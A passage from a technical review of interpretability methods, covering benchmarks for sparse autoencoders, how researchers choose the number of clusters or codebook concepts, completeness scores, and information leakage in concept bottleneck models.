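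The best handicapped versions came close to the ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on single-latent probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts with RAVEL. However, the last two scores belong to different versions, as these results for one design at an L0 of 160 show:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
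|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Across three layers of two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, although the gaps were often small.

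The soft-frozen version is also much less random than its name suggests. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a latent can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that direction. A random direction in this space typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature. The editing score of 0.73 therefore shows only that editing works with imprecise directions. Raising the limit to 0.95 lowers the reachable similarity to about 0.31, and the editing score was still 0.68, compared with 0.55 for fully random directions.

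### How probing can track quality and still reward random parts

Chanin's correlations can be consistent with the results for frozen SAEs, because a correlation depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are. Chanin also tested an SAE with random weights on Gemma-2-2B. With five latents, it scored 0.744 on probing, compared with 0.858 for the trained SAE. Guessing would score 0.5, so the random SAE achieved about two thirds of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Among thousands of random latents, a few will correlate with almost any label. The scores can still put trained SAEs in the right order within the remaining range.

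Probing also doesn't use the latents' directions. When Chanin shuffled the directions among the latents of a trained SAE, the probing score barely changed (0.857 against 0.858) and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790, but the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An ordinary SAE learns its encoder and directions together, so a good score for one is some evidence about the other. Freezing the directions removes this connection, which would explain why the frozen decoder version does well on probing and badly on editing.

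The two studies also differ in how many latents the classifier could use. The correlation of 0.87 was for classifiers using 16 latents, and with one latent it was between 0.48 and 0.70. In the study of frozen SAEs, the gap between the trained SAE and the best handicapped version grew from 0.03 with one latent to 0.05 with five.

A researcher can use probing on many datasets to compare SAEs trained in the ordinary way, if their scores differ by enough. A high score does not show that the SAE's directions correspond to anything in the network. The researcher can get a baseline for that score by also training a frozen version of the chosen SAE, and should compare the two on each test separately, because the same frozen version can do well on one test and badly on another.

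### Interpretability and steering

Many people want interpretable latents because they hope to use them to control a model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering. They used 90 SAEs covering three language models, five designs and six L0s from about 50 to 820, and took interpretability scores from SAEBench. To steer a model, they added a latent's direction to the model's activations while it answered an instruction. Another language model then rated how well the answer expressed the latent's concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text.

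Kendall's coefficient between the rankings of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by interpretability and by steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. The coefficient is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was therefore also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

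Agreement was highest, at 0.54, in the sparsest SAEs, which had an L0 of about 50. At L0s of 520 and 820 it was slightly negative, though not distinguishable from zero. Each L0 had only 15 SAEs, so the trend is uncertain.

Steering scores also depend heavily on which latents a researcher picks from an SAE. Wang and colleagues looked for latents that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words. Using only these latents more than doubled the average steering score on each of the three models, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 (out of 2) on Gemma-2-2B. They kept the best-scoring group of latents for each SAE, so part of the gain may be selection noise.

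Interpretability did not predict how much an SAE gained from this selection (−0.069, with an interval that includes zero). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability may be irrelevant, or even harmful, for the latents that steer best. But they measured the gain as a percentage of the SAE's original score, which can be large simply because the original score was low. A direct test would compare interpretability with the steering scores after selection.

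### Unstable interpretability scores

An SAE's interpretability score also depends on the choice of texts, the activating examples drawn for each latent, and the language model that describes the latents. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied these choices and the wording of the descriptions, using four scoring methods and two language models. For every method and both models, the choices together accounted for more of the variance in scores than the SAE's design did. The design's share was highest, at 11%, for detection, in which a language model judges whether whole passages activate the latent. In that case, the choice of texts accounted for 50%.

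The small share for design could mean that the designs tested are about equally interpretable. Even so, if two papers used different texts, a difference between their scores is weak evidence that one SAE is better.

Scores for individual latents were especially unstable. When only the random draw of examples changed, lasting differences between latents accounted for 18% of the variance in detection scores on one model and 7% on the other. The ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. Rewording a description affected scores much less than redrawing the examples did.

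This is compatible with Chanin's finding that the average interpretability score is steady enough to detect a difference of 0.016. His average covers 1,000 latents, and if their errors are independent, the noise in the average is about 32 times smaller than in one latent's score. A researcher can therefore compare SAEs by their average, as long as the texts and language models stay the same, but should not pick out individual latents from one draw. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation with new draws. They advise caution if lasting differences between latents explain less than half of the variance, or if the top latents overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance.

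### Different tasks select different SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues found no SAE width or L0 that was best on every test. Interpretability scores were better at low L0s, while loss recovered was better at high ones. SCR and TPP work in similar ways, but SCR was usually highest at L0s between 20 and 200, while TPP tended to keep improving as L0 rose.

The best width also varied. Wider SAEs had better reconstruction and interpretability but more feature absorption. If a person can inspect and remove only about ten latents, a narrow SAE removes an unwanted concept more completely, because wide SAEs split features across more latents. With up to 500 removals, neither had a clear advantage. Wider SAEs were worse for probing in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, and results were mixed in later layers.

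Some of these patterns rest on SCR and TPP, which Chanin's audit found unreliable. Others may depend on how the SAEs were trained. In the first release of the benchmark, SAEs of the oldest design seemed to show less absorption than newer ones. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, the oldest design showed the most absorption. They think it showed less at first because many latents in the original SAEs never activated.

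Matryoshka SAEs may avoid part of the trade-off, since their scores mostly held steady or improved as width increased. Karvonen and colleagues report that these SAEs did best on five of the eight tests, but two of those five are SCR and TPP.

Averaging the eight scores would hide these differences, because a gain in reconstruction could cancel a loss in interpretability that matters more for the task. Someone who wants readable latents may reasonably choose a lower L0 than someone who wants to replace a model's activations with the least damage. Neither choice shows which SAE better describes how the model reaches its answers. RAVEL comes closest to testing that, but only for facts about entities such as cities and Nobel laureates. A researcher studying how a model judges the sentiment of a review would need an intervention test built for that behaviour.

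## Choosing the number of clusters or extracted concepts

Clustering is an older approach than SAEs, and the researcher usually has to choose the number of groups. The studies in this section use between five and 1,000. Most set the number by habit, by looking at the groups, or by a rule about their size, but some use task scores. The best-known of these scores, the completeness score, measures agreement with the dataset's labels, although it is meant to show how well concepts explain a model.

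### From activations to named groups

The researcher clusters or factorises the activations from one layer, for whole inputs or for parts such as words or image segments. A person or a language model then looks at the members of each group and names what they have in common.

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) used hierarchical clustering to group about 210,000 word occurrences in news text. The method starts with each occurrence in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variance within groups. This produces a tree, and cutting it at different heights gives different numbers of groups.

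In the final set of 1,000 groups, one contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and its neighbour in the tree contained those used for sums of money. These two would merge if there were too few groups, and the description would lose a distinction that BERT makes. Using too many groups spreads one concept over several of them, much as wide SAEs split features, and makes some groups too small to name.

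Checking that the groups look meaningful doesn't settle how many to use, because fewer, broader groups would have looked meaningful too. Three annotators examined 279 of the 1,000 groups and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. They also considered merging neighbouring groups, and judged that the merged group would still make sense in 142 of 187 cases (76%).

### How researchers have set the number

Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 groups to avoid having many with more than 1,000 word occurrences or many with fewer than five different words. This rule needs no labels, but it depends on the amount of text. Their groups contain about 210 occurrences on average. With five times as much text, 1,000 groups would average more than 1,000 occurrences each, so the rule would require more groups even though BERT had not changed.

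*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) followed the same advice for each dataset. It used 600 clusters for the datasets on parts of speech and toxic comments, and 400 for those on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another.

Work on images has used far fewer concepts. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) introduced ACE, which clusters image segments from one class, removes outliers, and ranks the groups by how often shifting the activations slightly toward a group raises the class's score. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, finds 10 groups per class by default and lets the user change the number. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) ran ACE on photographs of metal parts with 25 groups, or 10 when it cut the images into fewer segments, because fewer segments usually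 give fewer groups of a usable size. CRAFT, which uses matrix factorisation, also requires the user to choose the number of concepts, but it can split a broad concept into narrower ones using activations from an earlier layer.

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) clustered the activation values of single neurons into ranges, from weak to strong. For each range, they searched for the combination of annotated concepts that best matched the image regions where the neuron's activation fell in that range. They used five ranges because adding more mostly repeated the same concepts and gave worse matches on average.

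In *GCExplainer*, Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) clustered the activations of graph neural networks. They tried between 5 and 30 clusters and settled on 10 for most datasets because larger numbers produced redundant concepts. They used 30 for datasets with more varied graphs.

Two recent methods learn a codebook, a list of K vectors, and assign each activation to the nearest one. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) both set K to 400.

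| Work | Number | Reason | Kind of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ConceptExplainer* | 10 per class | Default setting | Convention |
| *SPACE*, running ACE | 10 or 25 | Number of usable groups | Internal criterion |
| Dalvi and colleagues | 1,000 | Size of groups | Internal criterion |
| Yu, Dalvi and colleagues | 400 or 600 | Dalvi and colleagues' advice, for each dataset | Internal criterion |
| La Rosa and colleagues | 5 per neuron | More gave repeated labels and worse matches | Inspection and internal criterion |
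| Magister and colleagues | 10 or 30 | Redundant concepts, variety of graphs | Inspection |
| Garg and colleagues | 400 | Accuracy of a probe, use of the codebook | Task score and internal criterion |
| Yu, Garg and colleagues | 400 | Effect on the model's output, earlier work | Intervention score and convention |

Most of these choices don't use label accuracy, so they avoid the bias it introduces. They can still be poor choices for the network under study, especially when a number chosen for one dataset is reused on another. For example, 400 was chosen for film reviews and sentence pairs in 2024, and Yu, Garg and colleagues now also use it for toxic comments, where the earlier paper used 600.

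### Codebook size in current methods

SAEs are now a central tool for decomposing activations, and codebooks are the current alternative for researchers who want a short list of groups. Codebooks also need far fewer computing resources than hierarchical clustering. Yu, Garg and colleagues used them to process 500,000 tokens in about nine minutes with 2.5 GB of memory, whereas hierarchical clustering needed 229 GB for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger sets. This makes it practical to try several codebook sizes.

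Yu, Garg and colleagues tried three with the language model RoBERTa on a news classification task. They removed the direction of each article's assigned concept from the activations and measured how much the model's confidence changed and how often its prediction changed.

| Codebook size | Change in confidence | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.720 | 81.8% |
| 400 | 0.729 | 87.9% |
| 800 | 0.712 | 78.9% |

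This is a better basis for the choice than label accuracy because it depends on the model's own output. But the researchers compared codebook sizes on only one model and one dataset, then used 400 everywhere. The differences in confidence between sizes are small, but large enough to change how the method ranks against others. In the main results for the same model and dataset, their method scores 0.726, hierarchical clustering 0.722 and k-means 0.718. A codebook of 200 would have put their method slightly behind hierarchical clustering, and one of 800 would have put it behind both.

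A large effect also doesn't show that the concept's name is right. With a for the activations and v for the concept's direction, the method replaces a with

a′ = a − (a·v / v·v) v

If a is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), removing the direction v from a leaves (0, 4). If v is also (3, 4), it leaves (0, 0). In k-means with one group per input, each group's direction would be the input's own activations, so removing it would delete them entirely. The effect on the output would probably be large, but the groups would explain nothing. Sizes between 200 and 800 are far from this extreme, and the effect was smaller at 800 than at 400, so this problem doesn't explain the ranking in the table.

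Garg and colleagues also removed concept directions, but they measured the effect on a probe trained on the task's labels. The next table shows their results for RoBERTa on film reviews. The last column gives the number of vectors that would produce the same spread of assignments if the method used them all equally.

| Codebook size | Probe accuracy after removal | Vectors in effective use |
|---|---|---|
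| 50 | 7.7% | 30 |
| 100 | 6.7% | 50 |
| 400 | 6.1% | 139 |
| 800 | 12.1% | 168 |
| 1,200 | 10.0% | 185 |

They treat lower accuracy as better and regard 400 as a good balance between capacity and efficient use. But each review is either positive or negative, so a probe with no information about sentiment would be right about half the time. At 6% accuracy, the probe is wrong about nearly every review, so removing the direction has reversed the information instead of erasing it. It isn't clear why 6% should indicate a better set of concepts than 12%. The probe also replaces RoBERTa's own output layer, so it may make different errors from RoBERTa.

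The last column is more informative. Tripling the codebook from 400 to 1,200 vectors raises the number in effective use by only a third. This is a reason not to go far above 400, and measuring effective use requires no labels.

### The completeness score

A set of meaningful groups may still leave out something the network needs for its predictions. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposes a score that measures whether a set of concepts is sufficient to recover those predictions.

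They start with a list of concept directions at one layer. For each part of an input, such as an image patch, they take the dot product of its activations with each direction, set small values to zero and rescale the rest. The results are the concept scores v(x). A small network q then turns these scores back into activations, and g, the second part of the explained model, turns the activations into an answer. The completeness score compares three accuracies:

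completeness = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_model − A_random)

A_concepts is the best accuracy any q can achieve in this way, A_model is the accuracy of the model being explained, and A_random is the accuracy of guessing. If these are 80%, 90% and 50%, completeness is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

The reasoning behind the score concerns the model's answers. If the concept scores contain everything that determines those answers, some q should make g(q(v(x))) close to f(x). However, the definition doesn't compare these two quantities. With y for the label in the dataset, it uses

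A_concepts = highest share of inputs, over all q, for which g(q(v(x))) gives y

A_model is the share of inputs for which f(x) gives the label y. Completeness can be 1 even when the model's predictions often differ from the predictions made from the concepts. For example, on a task with two possible answers, if both sets of predictions are right 80% of the time but wrong on different inputs, completeness is 1 and they disagree on 40% of inputs.

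Yeh and colleagues see an advantage in passing the score through g, because the score then depends on the model's own weights. This offers limited protection, because q can convert any predictive information into activations that g responds to. In the earlier example of crows and gulls, q could turn "water" into the activations for light wings, giving a completeness of (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1.33 for a cue that the classifier does not use.

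The labels also influence which concepts the method finds. It learns the directions and q together by maximising the probability g assigns to the label, with extra terms that favour coherent and distinct concepts. The more mistakes the model makes, the more training favours concepts that would correct them.

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, argue that a measure of a concept's influence on a model should not depend on the true answers. Whether applicants repaid their loans, for example, is irrelevant to how much their profession influenced the model's decisions. They therefore replace y with the model's own answer. A_model then equals 1, and completeness becomes output agreement corrected for guessing:

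corrected completeness = (output agreement − A_random) / (1 − A_random)

This gives the water cue 0.48 and the wing cue 1, which is the right order.

Feng and colleagues also prove that q needs no training when there is one yes-or-no concept and the model has two possible answers. The best strategy is to guess the model's more common answer for inputs with the concept and its more common answer for inputs without it. Suppose 60% of photographs show dark wings, and the model labels 90% of these "crow" and 80% of the rest "gull". The best possible agreement with the model is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86.

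### When one missing concept removes everything

Yeh and colleagues give an example in which every concept is essential. A model receives m true-or-false inputs, each independently true half the time, and answers "true" when an odd number of them are true. The inputs are the concepts. Given all m concepts, q can reproduce every answer, so completeness is (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1.

Now take m = 3 and leave out the third input. If the first input is true and the second is false, the model answers "true" when the third is false and "false" when the third is true. The two answers are equally likely, and the same is true for every other combination of the first two inputs. The best possible accuracy is therefore 0.5, and completeness falls to (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0. Someone who added concepts one at a time until the score stopped rising would choose too few, because the score stays at zero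 until the last concept is added.

With clusters, by contrast, a low completeness score can correctly indicate that there are too few. The four combinations of two inputs lie at the corners of a square. K-means with two clusters splits the square down the middle, and each half contains one "true" and one "false" answer, so completeness is 0. With three clusters, two corners have their own cluster and the other two share one, so accuracy is 0.75 and completeness is 0.5. With four clusters, completeness is 1.

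### GCExplainer and explanations that beat the model

Magister and colleagues use completeness in this way for graph neural networks, which process items, called nodes, and the connections between them. In BA-Shapes, one of their artificial datasets, 80 "houses" of five nodes each are attached to a random graph of 300 nodes. The network has to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as part of the random graph.

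Their version of the score leaves out more of the network than Yeh and colleagues' does. They assign inputs to clusters, train a decision tree to predict the dataset's labels from the clusters, and report the tree's accuracy on test data. If the tree's only input is a node's cluster number, its best possible prediction is the most common label in that cluster. The score uses neither the network's answers nor its output layer, and it doesn't correct for guessing.

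| Dataset | Completeness | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.964 | 0.956 |
| BA-Grid | 1.000 | 0.952 or 0.990 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.713 | 0.869 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 0.967 | 0.899 |

The paper reports the network's accuracy on BA-Grid as 95.2% in its main results but 99.0% in its appendix. The figures for another dataset, BA-Community, differ in the opposite direction, so the main results probably swap the two datasets' accuracies.

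For Mutagenicity, where the network predicts whether a molecule causes mutations, Magister and colleagues conclude from the low score that some concepts are missing and that k must increase. The square example shows that this diagnosis can be right, but the score alone doesn't establish the cause. For BA-Community, they instead attribute the score of 0.678 to nodes from the random graphs dominating the clusters. The Mutagenicity score might also be low because the effect of one group of atoms depends on the rest of the molecule, and the clusters may lose that information.

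They also write that the concepts describe 71.3% of the Mutagenicity dataset. Always giving the more common of the two labels would "describe" at least half of it. Yeh and colleagues' formula, which corrects for guessing, gives (0.713 − 0.5) / (0.869 − 0.5) ≈ 0.58 when guessing accuracy is set at 50%.

Raising k is also an unreliable way to test the diagnosis. When a cluster splits in two, the tree can give each half its own most common label, so the tree's accuracy on the training data cannot fall. With one cluster per node, training accuracy would be perfect. Measuring accuracy on test data limits this effect, but finer clusters may still predict the labels better by separating inputs that the rest of the network treats alike.

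On BA-Grid, the tree built on the clusters classifies every test node correctly, while the network classifies 99% correctly, according to the appendix. If the test nodes are the same, the tree disagrees with the network on exactly the nodes the network gets wrong, so it explains none of the network's mistakes. Magister and colleagues interpret a score above the network's accuracy on BA-Shapes as a sign that the set of concepts is complete. A better interpretation is that the clusters contain information about the labels that the output layer does not fully use, or that the tree scored higher by chance.

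Luck could plausibly explain the gaps on the artificial datasets. BA-Shapes has 700 nodes, with a fifth held out for testing, so the difference between 0.964 and 0.956 is about one node. On BA-Grid, the difference between 99% and 100% is about two nodes. The gap of nearly seven points on REDDIT-BINARY looks more substantial, but many of the paper's other scores for that dataset are simple fractions such as 3/7 and 3/8, which suggests very small test sets. The tree and the network also may not have been tested on the same examples.

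On BA-Shapes, the score did rule out 5 clusters as clearly too few. Completeness was 0.810 with 5 clusters, 0.964 with 10 and 0.956 with 15. The visualised groups also became more specific from 5 to 10, but the difference in completeness between 10 and 15 is again about one node. On REDDIT-BINARY, three runs each with 20, 30 and 40 clusters all scored between 0.937 and 0.948, and repeating k-means with the same k changed the score more than changing k did. Magister and colleagues sensibly preferred 20, the smallest value.

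They recommend choosing k by completeness while checking the visualised concepts for redundancy, and they warn in the appendix that the scores alone are not enough. For example, hierarchical clustering also reached a completeness of 1.000 on BA-Grid, but its groups were less consistent and harder to interpret.

Training the tree on the network's answers instead of the labels would fix much of this. A score of 1 would then mean that the clusters reproduce all the network's answers, including its mistakes, and no explanation could score higher than the model. The score would still tend to rise with k, so a researcher should choose the smallest k whose score is within the variation between repeated runs of the best score.

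### Criteria that use no labels

The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For each point, a is the average distance to the other members of its cluster and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The researcher averages the silhouette over all points and picks the k with the highest average. This method favours broad groups when the data have several levels. Suppose a layer separates numbers from place names, divides the numbers into percentages and money, and divides the names into two kinds as well. Let points be 1 apart within each kind, 2 apart between the two kinds of number or the two kinds of name, and 10 apart between numbers and names. With four clusters, the silhouette is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. With two, the average distance within a cluster is about 1.5, and the silhouette is (10 − 1.5) / 10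 = 0.85. The method therefore picks two clusters over four, even if later layers treat percentages and money very differently.

Reconstruction error doesn't show when to stop adding clusters, so researchers look for an elbow, the point after which the error falls more slowly. The curve may not have one. For points spread evenly along a line, the error is proportional to 1/k², where k is the number of clusters, so it falls to 25% of its one-cluster value with two clusters, 11% with three and 6% with four. This curve bends, but no value of k stands out, and the apparent position of the elbow depends on the range of k plotted. Dalvi and colleagues tried both the elbow and the silhouette on BERT and found neither reliable.

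A third option is to choose the number of clusters by how stable they are. The researcher repeats the clustering with new random seeds or on random halves of the data and checks whether the same pairs of points end up together. This exposes groups that depend on chance, such as those behind the changing scores on REDDIT-BINARY. But a single cluster containing everything is perfectly stable, and a few broad clusters are often more stable than many fine ones.

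None of these three criteria involves the layers after the clustered one, so they can show that a grouping is arbitrary or describes the activations badly, but not that the network uses it.

An untrained network is a useful control. When La Rosa and colleagues applied their method to networks with random weights, every range of activations received labels made of colours and very general concepts, such as "black or blue or grey". In a trained image network, 93% of the weakest ranges and 37% of the second weakest had labels of this kind, but none of the two strongest did. On average, about 1.3 of each neuron's five ranges therefore had labels that an untrained network could also have produced. If increasing k mostly adds groups like these, the extra groups are of little help in understanding what the network has learned.

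People can also test whether the groups reveal the model's predictions. Garg and colleagues showed 14 annotators word clouds of the concepts behind the model's predictions for 19 film reviews, without the reviews themselves, and asked them what the model had predicted. The annotators were right 78% of the time with codebook concepts and 54% with hierarchical clustering. The researchers had chosen roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, so an annotator who always named the review's true sentiment would have been right about half the time. This separates agreement with the model's output from accuracy on the true label. The same design could compare different values of k, though 19 reviews would be too few to separate values that perform similarly.

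## Choosing the concept set of a concept bottleneck model

Researchers name the concepts in a concept bottleneck model in advance, whereas they name clusters of activations after finding them. The list of concepts is part of the model, so choosing it by accuracy cannot misdescribe the model's computation. However, a concept's score can come to carry information that its name doesn't describe. This extra information usually raises accuracy, so accuracy can't be used to detect the mismatch.

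### How researchers make the list

Some concept lists come from experts, like the bird attributes that Koh and colleagues used. Few datasets have such annotations. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 of them used the same bird dataset, CUB.

Other lists come from a language model. In *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the most important visual parts of each class, then for the typical shape, colour and size of each part, and discarded entries longer than 40 characters. They wanted only concepts a person can see. Earlier lists had included concepts such as "animal" for recognising cats, which nobody could usefully correct in a photograph.

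These lists vary widely in length. A common one for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has 143 concepts, and the one for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, has 892. Some methods use up to ten thousand, according to Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*

Methods also differ in how they obtain concept labels. A label-free concept bottleneck model trains a layer on top of an existing network until its scores match those of CLIP, which measures how well a phrase fits an image. VLG-CBM gets its labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that also marks where the concept appears. Debole and colleagues compared such labels with human ones. On CUB, CLIP's labels had a precision of 53% and a recall of 58%, while Grounding DINO's had 97% and 90%. On Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-drawn objects,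 none of the three models they tried had a precision above 32%. A concept score can therefore fail to measure the concept it is named after, even before any hyperparameters are tuned.

Discover-then-Name, like the method of De Santis and colleagues, takes its concepts from an SAE, but it uses CLIP to name them. The researcher cannot fix the vocabulary in advance, and chooses the SAE's width instead of the length of a concept list.

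### Scores that carry more than their names

Suppose a bird model has only one concept, "has a beak", and must tell crows from gulls, which are equally common. Every bird has a beak, so the correct value of this concept allows at most 50% accuracy. But the model outputs the concept as a probability. If it gives crows 0.95 and gulls 0.85, both scores mean "has a beak", yet a final layer that predicts "crow" above 0.9 is always right. Using this extra information in the concept score is called leakage. The model's explanation for every crow is that it has a beak, and a person who corrects a gull's score from 0.85 to 1 changes the prediction to "crow".

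Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a similar case from artificial points in four groups, arranged so that the concept carried no information about the answer. A classifier was right 85.6% of the time when given the concept's probability, and 49.5% of the time when that probability was rounded to 0 or 1. They also repeated a test by Mahinpei and colleagues, in which the task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones and the only concepts were "is a 3" and "is a 4". Even with every 3 and 4 removed from the data, accuracy was 67.3% using probabilities and 50.5% using rounded ones.

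The concept networks in these tests were trained without the task labels. They still leaked because a network tends to give similar inputs similar scores, so the scores preserve information about more than the property each concept is named after.

When a concept model is used as a surrogate for an existing network, leakage can also cause it to misdescribe that network, even when their outputs agree closely. In the beak example, the concept model could match the original classifier on every input and still attribute every answer to beaks.

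### Where accuracy enters the choice

Accuracy influences the concept list from the start. Researchers ask a language model for features that would help identify each class, so it proposes features associated with those classes. They may then lengthen the list until accuracy stops rising, or drop concepts that do not seem to improve it.

Dropping concepts can remove the ones that are most useful for a person to correct. Skirzyński and colleagues made a benchmark of drawings of two types of robot, whose body parts differ according to a rule the researchers set. Having knees was one relevant concept, but the model detected it no better than chance. Fixing the concept's weight at zero, which effectively removes it, made the model more accurate. But knees were the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers corrected every concept, accuracy rose by only 1 to 2 points for the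 model that ignored knees and by about 8 points for the model that used them, which made the model that used knees more accurate.

Choosing settings by task accuracy also affects how much weight training gives to predicting the concepts correctly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a search over 270 combinations of settings for its method, which selected the combination with the highest accuracy on the final answer. One setting was λ, the weight on concept prediction. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 raised answer accuracy from 71.2% to 75.0% and reduced concept accuracy only from 86.5% to 86.1%. Choosing by answer accuracy would therefore favour the lower weight, and the drop in concept accuracy would be easy to miss.

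Lowering λ may increase leakage. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial data, with probabilities as scores, and found that leakage rose as λ fell. They describe this experiment as preliminary.

### Why a long list of unrelated words can work

Many concept models compute each score as a weighted sum of a network's activations. Suppose the activations are a₁ for dark wings and a₂ for water, and the list consists of two irrelevant words, "teapot" and "Tuesday", with these scores:

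teapot = a₁ + a₂

Tuesday = a₁ − a₂

A final layer that gives each word a weight of ½ recovers exactly a₁, the wing activation, so it can separate crows from gulls as well as it could if the list had contained "dark wings".

The same holds for any number of activations d. If the concept scores are s = Wa, where a is the vector of activations and W is a matrix of weights, a final layer with weights r computes rWa. When the list has at least d concepts, and d of their directions are linearly independent, some r makes rW equal to any linear classifier on the original activations. The choice of words then has no effect on the best possible accuracy. With fewer concepts, some information is lost. If their directions are random, k concepts preserve on average k/d of the squared length of the classifier's direction. If d is 512, five concepts preserve about 1% and 100 preserve about 20%.

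*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a test that is close to using random words as concepts. Before training, the researcher shuffled the concept labels so that each photograph had the labels of another. The labels kept their frequencies and correlations but no longer described the images. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should fall to chance accuracy, which is 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

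On CIFAR-100, the label-free model had an accuracy of 0.653 with shuffled labels, about the same as its 0.648 with the real ones. A model with binary scores fell to 0.010. On CIFAR-10, two models with binary scores had accuracies of 0.125 and 0.129, slightly above chance.

The label-free method normally discards any concept whose learned scores fail to match CLIP's, but the researcher switched this filter off for the test because it would have removed every concept. The test therefore shows how much the final layer can extract from meaningless scores, not that an ordinary label-free model's scores are meaningless. It also shows that the filter matters, so loosening it to gain accuracy is a bad idea.

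Most methods limit the final layer with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. The strength of this penalty is another setting that researchers can tune by accuracy, and a weaker penalty lets each answer draw on more concepts. Srivastava, Yan and Weng, who developed VLG-CBM, proposed controlling this through the number of effective concepts (NEC):

NEC = number of non-zero weights in the final layer / number of possible answers

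With 200 species and 1,000 non-zero weights, NEC is 5, an average of 5 non-zero weights per species. Comparing concept lists at the same NEC keeps a long list from performing better merely because the final layer adds up more concept scores.

A long list still keeps some of its advantage, because training can pick the best five words out of thousands for each answer, much as probes found useful latents in random SAEs. NEC also doesn't limit how much information a single score carries. The beak model uses only one concept, so its NEC is at most 1, yet all of its accuracy above 50% comes from leakage.

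### Testing the scores

If a concept has nothing to do with the answer, the model's scores for it should not predict the answer. Debole and colleagues use this idea to measure leakage across a whole list of concepts. They order the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer, then train a pair of classifiers on the first concept, another pair on the first two, and so on. In each pair, one classifier predicts the answer from the correct concept values and the other from the model's scores. Leakage is the average amount by which the classifiers trained on scores do better, rescaled so that the maximum is 1.

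Several models used the same expert-written concept lists, which isolates the effect of how the models learned the concepts. The results below are for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes. The answer score is F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Source of the concept labels | Answer score | Concept score | Leakage |
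|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| CLIP, similarities used directly | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| CLIP, label-free model | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Grounding DINO, VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| LLaVA, asked about each concept | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

Choosing by the answer score would favour the label-free model over the one trained on human labels, although the label-free model's concepts match their names much less well. The concept scores are supposed to be AUCs, but an AUC below 0.5 would normally mean worse than guessing, so only their order is easy to interpret. The model trained on human labels also leaks considerably, so expert labels are not enough to prevent leakage.

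On CUB, the measure is 0.01 for both CLIP-based models, even though their concept scores are only 0.25. The correct attributes nearly determine a bird's species, so no model's scores can predict it much better. A model can therefore have low leakage even if its concepts are badly named.

Makonnen and colleagues define leakage in terms of information. With y for the answer, c for the correct concept values and ĉ for the model's scores,

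label leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

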